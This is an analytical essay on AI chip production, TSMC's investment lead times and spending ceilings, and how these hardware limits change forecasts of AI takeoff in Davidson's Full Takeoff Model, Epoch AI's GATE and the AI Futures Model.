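Between 2022 and 2025, yearly shipments of AI computing capacity grew about 50-fold and spending on AI chips about 19-fold, while the five buyers' capital spending grew 2.6-fold and TSMC's 1.1-fold. The buyers' capital spending hardly changed in 2023, when spending on AI chips almost quadrupled, so they probably funded much of the increase by cutting other purchases.

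### More chips or dearer chips

Spending on chips is the number of chips times their average price, so a ceiling in dollars limits only the total, not the number or the price separately. Nvidia's sales show how much a limit on spending alone leaves out. The next table combines Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales and prices. Data for January 2022 are missing.

| Nvidia AI chips | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
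|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 0.77M | 1.3M | 3.8M | 4.5M |
| Performance per chip (H100 = 1) | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 2.0 |
| Average price per chip | $13,000 | $26,000 | $24,000 | $34,000 |
| Total spending | $10B | $34B | $94B | $153B |
| Computing capacity, in H100-equivalents | 0.27M | 1.1M | 3.3M | 8.9M |

In 2024 Nvidia sold three times as many chips as the year before, with similar performance and at a slightly lower price. In 2025 it sold only 16% more chips, but the average chip had 2.3 times the performance and cost 40% more. Annual growth in spending fell from 2.8-fold in 2024 to 1.6-fold in 2025, while growth in the computing capacity sold fell only from 3.0-fold to 2.7-fold. Spending growth in 2024 would therefore have exceeded a ceiling of doubling each year, while growth in 2025 would have stayed below it.

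The average price also depends on whether it includes the chip designer's profit. Google's TPU v6e performs 93% as many 8-bit operations as an H100. Google pays its suppliers about $4,100 for one, while buyers of the H100 paid about $26,000 in 2025. Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays and Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's relatively high margin. A dollar spent on the TPU therefore buys almost six times as much computing capacity, and a company that switched from H100s to TPUs could spend less and still get more compute.

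The results of Broadcom, which makes Google's chips, give an idea of how much of the extra money becomes profit. Its operating margin was 67.9% on revenue of $29.6 billion in the quarter to July 2026, according to TIKR's *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Just Locked In Broadcom’s Q3 Earnings Through 2028*, an article on an investor site. The growth rates in the article imply that the margin was about 65.5% a year earlier and that 71 cents of each additional dollar of revenue became operating profit. Broadcom also sells software, so the margin on AI chips alone may be different.

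Epoch AI's prices can't show whether scarcity is raising the price of the same chip, because Epoch AI assigns most chips one price for their whole sales life. Rental prices are a better guide. They normally fall as hardware ages, but *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that they were still rising in March 2026 even for Nvidia's Hopper chips (the family that includes the H100), which were almost two generations old.

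Memory may push prices up further. Chiam and colleagues say that prices of ordinary memory have risen so fast that its profit margins are close to or above those in existing contracts for high-bandwidth memory. Memory makers then have little reason to switch more wafers to AI unless their customers pay more, and Chiam and colleagues expect this to show in the 2027 contracts. Memory makes up 63% of the component costs of AI chips, so a 50% rise in its price would raise those costs by about 32% without increasing chip output.

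### Two ways to split the growth

Some forecasters, such as Dean, calculate compute growth by multiplying growth in chip production by growth in performance per chip. Others multiply growth in investment by growth in performance per dollar, which is closer to Davidson's equation. This table shows year-on-year growth in Nvidia's sales, which fit both breakdowns. It measures production in pieces of silicon because a Blackwell chip, the generation Nvidia introduced in late 2024, joins two pieces that are each about as large as the H100's.

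| Growth factor | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon used | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Compute per piece of silicon | 0.97 | 1.4 |
| Dollars spent | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Compute per dollar | 1.1 | 1.65 |
| Compute shipped, by either route | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The two routes must agree on past data, because the price cancels out. They can differ in a forecast, where people estimate the factors separately. In an online exchange about growth after 2028, one forecaster assumed flat investment and 1.4-fold yearly gains in performance per dollar. Another assumed yearly growth of 1.3-fold in production and 1.2-fold in efficiency, about 1.56-fold in total. The second suspected that profit margins, wages and equipment costs along the supply chain were confounding the performance-per-dollar figure. The first then added investment growth of 1.1-fold a year, which brought his total to 1.54-fold. They agreed that about 1.55-fold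 yearly growth was plausible until 2045.

But the two sets of assumptions aren't a good check on each other just because they agree on the total. If spending grows 1.1-fold a year and chip production 1.3-fold, the price of a chip must fall by 15% a year, reaching a seventeenth of its starting level after 17 years. Nvidia's price per piece of silicon fell by about 11% in 2024 and 14% in 2025, so the rate isn't absurd for a few years, but it looks doubtful over 17. Even if profit were three quarters of the price of a chip, removing all of it would only cut the price to a quarter.

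Short-term growth in performance per dollar is also a poor basis for extrapolation. Epoch AI finds average growth of 49% a year since 2023, but the series was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The growth rate also depends on how performance is measured. Epoch AI says that chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. It rates the GB300 about 50% above the GB200, the earlier Blackwell chip, presumably for its faster low-precision arithmetic. Both chips perform 8-bit operations at the same rate, and counting only those operations reduces the 2025 gain to about 68%.

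The production route is more useful for the next few years because an analyst can compare its first factor with factory plans. The investment route is more useful for a period when buyers run out of money before factories run out of capacity.

### Why TSMC waited

Chiam and colleagues point out that the buildout began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending passed its previous peak only in 2025. They say the company was "caught flat-footed". Because TSMC lacks clean rooms for new machines, they expected it to fall short of demand for another two years, until about March 2028. According to Stratechery, Wei said in January that the $52 to $56 billion TSMC then planned to spend in 2026 would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, and that he was aiming at 2028 and 2029. TSMC's 2026 budget therefore can't explain the chips its customers bought that year.

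After ChatGPT's release, TSMC took more than two years to decide on record investment, and it will need about three more to get much capacity from it. The whole response takes more than five years, almost twice as long as construction. A model that started a three-year lead time in late 2022 would predict that the new fabs would be running by late 2025, more than two years too early, because it would assume that chipmakers order fabs as soon as their customers want more chips.

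Stratechery calls TSMC's caution extremely rational. Almost all of a chipmaker's costs are capital, so they don't shrink if customers stay away. If TSMC builds too little, its customers lose most of the income, since they have no better supplier. Stratechery concludes that only competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC take more risk. This may underestimate customers' influence. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes how TSMC committed $10 billion in 2013 to capacity for Apple alone because Apple promised to fill it. Buyers who take on some of the risk can apparently get factories started sooner.

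TSMC also had a good reason to hold back in 2023, when some of its advanced lines were partly idle and AI processors used very few of its wafers. It then greatly increased its output of AI chips without new buildings.

### Testing the limits on past data

Davidson's growth ceiling would have failed badly as a forecast of AI chips. The table applies the ceiling from 2022 to 2025, using continuous growth rates, as he does.

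| Quantity | Growth from 2022 to 2025 | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's revenue | 1.5-fold | 14% |
| **Davidson's ceiling, best guess** | 1.9-fold | 22% |
| Capital spending, five largest buyers | 2.6-fold | 32% |
| **Davidson's ceiling, top of his range** | 3.3-fold | 40% |
| Silicon in Nvidia's AI chips | 10-fold | 77% |
| Dollars spent on Nvidia's AI chips | 15-fold | 91% |
| Computing capacity of Nvidia's AI chips | 33-fold | 117% |

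Sales of AI chips grew faster than the ceiling in every year, in both dollars and silicon. Computing capacity can grow faster than the ceiling in Davidson's model, which adds gains in operations per dollar separately. Growth at the ceiling, combined with his starting rate of 26% a year for those gains, would increase capacity 4.2-fold over the three years, an eighth of the actual multiple.

TSMC's revenue growth, however, stayed well below Davidson's 22% ceiling. If sales grow 44% in 2026, as the company forecasts, the average over four years would still be about 19%. Davidson's figure was a fair estimate for the factories as a whole, but not for AI chips, which used a few percent of the factories' output. AI chips could grow many times faster than the industry by taking over lines that other products were using. The ceiling should fit AI chips better once they fill most of the advanced lines.

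GATE has no spending cap, so this comparison tests how much hardware its formula predicts for a given amount of spending. By the end of 2024, the AI chips shipped since 2022 totaled about 6.9 million H100-equivalents, or 2 × 10^29 operations a year. Buyers spent $196 billion on chips in 2025, close to GATE's opening budget of $200 billion. With the default settings, the formula converts that spending into 2.4 million H100-equivalents, while the industry shipped about 14 million.

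Better chips explain some of the gap, since an H100-equivalent cost about $14,000 on average in 2025, less than half of GATE's starting price. With $14,000 as the frictionless price, the formula gives 3.6 million H100-equivalents. Even the least restrictive settings in Epoch AI's ranges, an exponent of 3 and a timescale of one year, give 6.4 million, less than half of the real figure of about 14 million. To reach that figure with the default settings and the original price, the planner would have to spend roughly $20 trillion, a hundred times the actual cost. By coincidence, GATE's planner spends this much on AI in its first year. The default simulation can therefore start with a believable amount of new hardware even though its spending and price are each about a hundred times too high.

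Money could still become a limit soon. Epoch AI finds that the five buyers' cash spending on equipment is growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations is growing 23%. If those trends continued, equipment spending would use up all of their operating cash starting around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. Further growth would then depend on borrowing, selling shares or running down savings, which would give lenders and shareholders more influence over its pace.

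### How far conversion can go

Output grew rapidly despite long lead times. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly shipments of AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, before growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year. Fabs ordered in response to ChatGPT contributed very little to this growth. Chipmakers increased output by improving the chips and converting existing lines.

The second source, AI's rising share of advanced wafers, is running out. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting the processors and networking chips that surround the AI chips. That increase would give AI about 1.4 times as many wafers even if total capacity did not grow. Going from 86% to 100% would add only 16% more. The older 5-nanometer lines have more room, but Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all moving their main AI chips to the 3-nanometer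 process.

Phones are the largest remaining source of wafers that TSMC could switch to AI chips. Chiam and colleagues put phones' use of 3-nanometer wafers at 437,000 in 2026. With a quarter of these, TSMC could make about 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips or 0.7 million more of Nvidia's Rubin. The TPUs would equal about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of everything shipped in 2025. Using every phone wafer for TPUs would yield about 14 million H100-equivalents, which matches all of 2025's shipments but is only 40% of the 35 million that the trend implies for 2026. TSMC could make this switch only once, and it would have to turn away phone makers, including Apple, which spent $24 billion at TSMC in 2025 and provided a fifth of its revenue, according to Kundojjala and colleagues.

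The extra processors would also need memory. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if sales of phones, computers and other consumer devices fell by a quarter, the memory freed would equal nearly 80% of the year's demand for high-bandwidth memory. But high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer area for the same amount of data, so the freed wafers would make only about 27% more of it. The ratio is approaching four with the next generation, which would cut the gain to 20%. Chiam and colleagues expect consumer sales to fall by only 10% to 15%, and think that memory makers have already planned for a fall of that size.

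## How much the choice changes forecasts of AI takeoff

Forecasters use takeoff models to estimate when somebody will first train human-level AI (AI able to do all cognitive tasks), how many copies of it the world's chips can run that year, and how fast output grows afterwards. A hardware limit affects these three estimates by very different amounts. The date depends on one training run, which a developer can enlarge by taking a bigger share of existing chips. The number of copies depends on the whole compute stock, and output growth depends partly on the number of copies.

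### Takeoff length in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson tested the inputs to the Full Takeoff Model by moving each one from a conservative value to an aggressive one while holding the rest at his best guesses. His summary for Open Philanthropy lists the seven that change takeoff speed most. In order, they are:

1. the compute needed to train human-level AI
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. how much faster research goes when the number of researchers doubles
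4. how much software improves with more research
5. how much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy
6. how far the remaining human tasks hold back research
7. how far extra thinking time can make up for a smaller training run.

Neither the growth rate of hardware spending nor the share ceiling is on the list.

In Davidson's hand calculation, which leaves out AI's own contribution to research, better software and better chips raise effective compute by about 70% a year after wake-up, and growth in chip production adds to that. The largest run's share of the world's chips also rises by 75% a year until it has grown tenfold. The table shows how many years it would take to cross the gap at the bottom, middle and top of Davidson's range for chip production.

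| Effective FLOP gap | Chip production grows 10% a year | 22% a year | 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 100-fold | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000-fold (best guess) | 8.6 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| 100 million-fold | 20 | 18 | 15 |

With the gap held at its best-guess value, varying chip production across its whole range changes the length of takeoff by 2.3 years, compared with more than 16 years for varying the gap across its own range. In Davidson's simulations, AI's help with research shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, so the 2.3-year difference would probably shrink to about one year.

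The effect of chip production also depends on the gap, and is about three months for a tenfold gap and more than five years for the largest. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objected to Davidson's method for this reason. Changing one input while the others stay at their defaults can mislead if those defaults make the input look weak or strong. The reviewer wanted the average effect of each input across many values of the others, and the joint effect of each pair of inputs. The average effect of the growth ceiling is hard to get from the 10,000 simulations, because Davidson assumed that fast growth in chip spending usually comes with fast growth in research spending.

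Spending assumptions have a clearer effect on the date of human-level AI. Davidson assumes that spending on the largest training run will rise faster and further than Cotra did. He estimates that this brings human-level AI forward by about two years, while AI's help with research and the economy brings it forward by about six.

### Adjustment costs in GATE

The hardware limit makes a larger difference in *GATE*. If the planner spent its default opening budget for AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, on hardware for three years, at a constant frictionless price and from the default opening stock, the settings of the adjustment cost would have this effect:

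| Exponent and timescale | Stock after one year (opening stock = 1) | Stock after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 year (cheapest expansion) | 18 | 410 |
| 4 and 2 years (default) | 5.8 | 62 |
| 5 and 4 years (dearest expansion) | 2.5 | 11 |

After three years, the lowest-cost settings in Epoch AI's range give 38 times as much hardware as the highest-cost settings. In the Full Takeoff Model, growth of 10% or 40% a year would give hardware stocks that differ by a factor of at most 2.5.

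Once AI has passed the starting threshold, GATE's planner automates about 15% of all tasks for each tenfold increase in effective training compute. If the largest training run grew in proportion to the hardware stock, a 38-fold difference in hardware would change automation by about 24 percentage points. This calculation ignores that the planner would also spend more or less in response to the settings. Even so, someone who uses GATE to forecast a date has more reason to worry about the adjustment cost than a user of Davidson's model has to worry about the growth ceiling.

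### From one system to billions of copies

Davidson counts human-level AI as achieved when a developer could run one copy. Full automation requires enough copies to replace everyone who does cognitive work. If R is the computing power available for running AI and c is the power that one copy needs, the number of copies is

N = R ÷ c.

Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, training takes 10^36 operations and running one copy takes 10^16 operations per second. If the training run lasts about four months, it uses 10^29 operations per second. The same chips could then run 10 trillion copies, which matches the figure in Davidson's summary. For this reason, a shortage of compute for running AI rarely delays automation in his simulations, and counting copies usually changes his results by less than a year.

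The conclusion depends on a very large training run. With a requirement of 10^31 operations, the same arithmetic gives 100 million copies, but with 10^28 it gives only 100,000. Davidson acknowledges that below about 10^28 there may be too few copies to speed up research much. A commenter on his framework similarly argued that a developer that buys most of TSMC's yearly output for a training run ends up with one AI system and needs more silicon to replace each human worker.

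Human-level AI would surprise people most if training it took far less compute than they expected. There would then be few copies of it just when chipmakers had the least warning. When Davidson also ran his simulations with a median training requirement of about 10^31 operations, the median date for full automation was 2033, a decade earlier than in his main results, and the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. A fab started at the beginning of such a takeoff would still be under construction at the end.

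The date and the number of copies are partly linked, because AI systems can often do better if they think for longer. In Davidson's example, a developer whose training run is ten times too small for human-level AI makes up for it with 100 times the thinking time. With plenty of chips, many copies of a weaker system could therefore do the work of human-level AI before anyone trains a human-level system. Including this effect brings full automation forward by about five years in Davidson's best-guess case. A lead time that reduces the compute stock would also delay the date by leaving less compute for thinking. At the ratio in Davidson's example, a stock half as large as the model predicts would require a training run 1.4 times as large.

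Davidson guesses that if unlimited copies of AI did all cognitive tasks but nobody added buildings or machines, world output would rise about sixfold. After that, extra copies would add almost nothing until people or robots built more physical capital. Chips and other machinery both take time to build. Chips matter a great deal to growth while AI workers are scarce, and other machinery matters more once they are plentiful.

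Five years before full automation, world output in the median simulation is doubling every 8.4 years. With two years left, the doubling time is 2.4 years, and with one year left it is 0.7 years. At that last rate, the economy would double about three or four times in the time it takes to build one fab. Davidson says the growth rates are probably too high because the model has no delay in putting AI to use. Physical lead times are another reason to think so, since much of the extra output would have to come from factories that didn't exist when the boom began.

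The *Monte Carlo analysis* results page on the model's website gives a 74% probability of "slow takeoff". Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If the results page uses that definition, 74% is probably too low, because lead times would delay the first one-year doubling and leave more time for a four-year doubling to happen first.

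### Human-level AI as a surprise

Suppose human-level AI arrives without warning, when the world's chips can run 100 million AI workers. That is within Epoch AI's range of 33 to 171 million agents for the hardware shipped by the end of 2027. Chips added in the latest year make up 60% of the stock, as in Dean's forecast for 2027. Each year, fabs already under construction and better chip designs raise additions 1.5-fold, 30% of the stock drops out of use, and better algorithms halve the compute each AI worker needs.

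Buyers respond to the news by tripling their orders, but new fabs take three years to deliver. The next table compares the result with two models that have no lead time. In one, chip production can grow by up to 40% a year, the top of Davidson's range, and chip designs improve 1.2-fold. In the other, buyers can immediately triple their spending and get all the chips they pay for.

| Years after arrival | AI workers, three-year lead time | AI workers, 40% growth ceiling | AI workers, tripled spending |
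|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 billion | 0.1 billion | 0.1 billion |
| 1 | 0.32 billion | 0.35 billion | 0.68 billion |
| 2 | 0.99 billion | 1.3 billion | 2.6 billion |
| 3 | 3.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 8.5 billion |
| 4 | 19 billion | 16 billion | 26 billion |

With the lead time, the number of AI workers still grows 30-fold in three years. Better algorithms account for a factor of 8, and chips that buyers would have received anyway account for a factor of 3.75. The tripled orders contribute nothing until year 4. A model with no lead time and tripled spending overestimates the number of AI workers at the end of year 3 by a factor of 2.8, while the 40% ceiling overestimates it by a factor of 1.5. With Davidson's best guess of 22%, production would grow about 1.25-fold a year, almost exactly what existing fabs and building sites provide in this example.

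Each AI worker could work as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees, so about 860 million of them would match the world's labour force of roughly 3.6 billion people. They would reach that number 14 months after arrival if tripled spending bought chips at once, or 22 months once the lead time is included. Ignoring the lead time puts this point eight months too early, which is a small error in a decade-long forecast but a large one for a company or government deciding how to respond.

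During those three years, buyers would compete for a fixed supply of chips, so rents would rise and only the most valuable work would go to AI. Davidson accepts that chip supply would then be "the key bottleneck of how many AIs we run". This fits with his finding that compute rarely delays automation, because a world with enough chips to replace every worker could still use many more, and chip owners could still charge a high price.

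AI might also shorten the lead time. Davidson expects that, years before human-level AI, weaker systems will be able to raise the output of existing fabs and speed up the construction of new ones. Greenblatt raised the more speculative possibility that very capable AI could bypass the chip supply chain, perhaps with nanotechnology. More output from existing fabs would help within the three years. Faster construction would help less in a true surprise, because weaker systems would have had little time to change how people build fabs.

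### Takeoff on software alone

If AI can improve itself quickly on existing chips, errors in the hardware forecast matter much less. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (September 2023), Davidson guessed that software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years. He thought software progress might become ten times faster once AI could do all AI research.

Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would then improve the software further. Let r be the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to the quality of the software, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips, which Davidson calls a software-only singularity.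 He expects the first doubling after human-level AI to take a month or less, and the table starts from a month.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 16-fold improvement | Time for a 1,000-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 15 months | 85 years |
| 1 | The same | 4 months | 10 months |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | 3.3 months | 5.8 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 2.6 months | 3.3 months |

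With r at 2, software would improve a thousandfold in less time than it takes to install the tools in a fab. Even with r at 0.5, where progress slows down, software would improve 16-fold in a little over a year. In the surprise example, algorithms must improve 2.8-fold to make up for the missing chips. That takes 18 months if software doubles every year, but only about six weeks with r at 2 and a first doubling of one month.

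The evidence for r is weak. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimated it from past progress in image recognition, a study of many kinds of algorithm, and an older study of progress in areas such as chess, which gave adjusted values of about 1, 1.2 and 2. Based on the first value, he thought a software-only singularity was about 50% likely if AI systems only became cheaper to run. He raised this to 85% because they would also become more capable, then lowered it for two hardware-related reasons.

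Researchers need compute for experiments, so a fixed stock of chips could hold up software progress. In the past, the number of chips available for testing new algorithms grew as the algorithms improved, so we can't tell from the data how much researchers would have achieved with a fixed number. Whether experiments would hold up progress depends on how many each further doubling of software efficiency requires. If the number stays constant, the total compute needed falls, since more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment uses. If the number doubles each time, the total stays the same. If it more than doubles, the total keeps growing, and a fixed stock of chips eventually runs short.

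Davidson thought it unlikely that the number would grow that fast if researchers were only making AI cheaper to run. Making AI more capable may require larger and more expensive experiments, though researchers could respond by testing ideas on a small scale, stopping unpromising runs early or reasoning more from theory. He would be surprised if the need for experiments stopped a software-only singularity at the start, but not if it did so after software had improved about a hundredfold. He therefore lowered his overall estimate of r from 3 to 2 and the probability from 85% to 70%.

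His other reason is that some algorithms improve mainly because people adapt them to larger machines. Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman commissioned a test of two chess programs, Fritz from 1998 and Stockfish from 2021, with small and large amounts of compute. If Stockfish's advantage came from adapting to modern hardware, it should have grown with more compute. Stockfish led by about 1,000 rating points with little compute and 800 with 100 times as much, which suggests that the improvement didn't depend on hardware. But Stockfish needed only a hundredth of Fritz's compute to match it at the small scale and about a five-hundredth at the large scale, which suggests that the improvement partly did depend on hardware. Davidson cut the probability to 65% and expected a singularity to improve software by a factor of 100 to 1,000 before it ended.

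Software also can't keep doubling every few weeks if each new generation of AI needs a training run of several months, unless developers find ways to update systems without retraining them from scratch. Davidson left this as an open question. The table above doesn't include this lead time for software.

These estimates date from 2023 and rest on a few data sets, so the 65% is a considered guess. How much the hardware limit matters depends largely on the disputed question of whether AI research needs large experiments. If AIs doing research can make progress mainly by thinking, the number of chips affects how many of them there are at the start and little else. If they need large experiments, a chip shortage also slows their research, and a model in which hardware arrives too early will also overestimate the speed of software progress. In both cases, output would still depend on physical capital.

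### A fixed schedule for compute

The AI Futures Project's current model, the AI Futures Model, focuses on the automation of AI research and handles hardware differently from GATE and the Full Takeoff Model. It has no spending limit that responds to AI's success. Instead, compute follows a projected path over calendar time, growing more slowly in later years. The model splits compute between running experiments and running AI systems that write code and do research, so users can see the trade-off between the two. Ideally, an extra chip would be equally useful in either role, but one commenter doubted that the model's split achieves this.

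The effect of the projected path appears when users change other inputs. One input sets how hard each doubling in the length of coding tasks AI can complete is, relative to the previous one. At 0.90, the model projects 2.7 years between an AI that fully automates coding and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. At 1.00, it projects more than four years. At 0.99, it projects the automated coder in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044.

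The likely explanation is that a higher value delays the automated coder until compute and the number of human researchers are both growing more slowly. The resulting difference of more than a year is similar to the effect of Davidson's whole range for chip production. It also shows that a forecast of takeoff length depends on when takeoff starts.

A fixed schedule avoids the mistake of letting money buy chips immediately. If forecasters base it on fabs already under construction, it accounts for lead times over the next few years. In the surprise example, such a schedule would match the lead-time path exactly until year 3, then fall behind as the new fabs open. In year 4 it would give 9 billion AI workers, fewer than half of the 19 billion that the tripled orders make possible.
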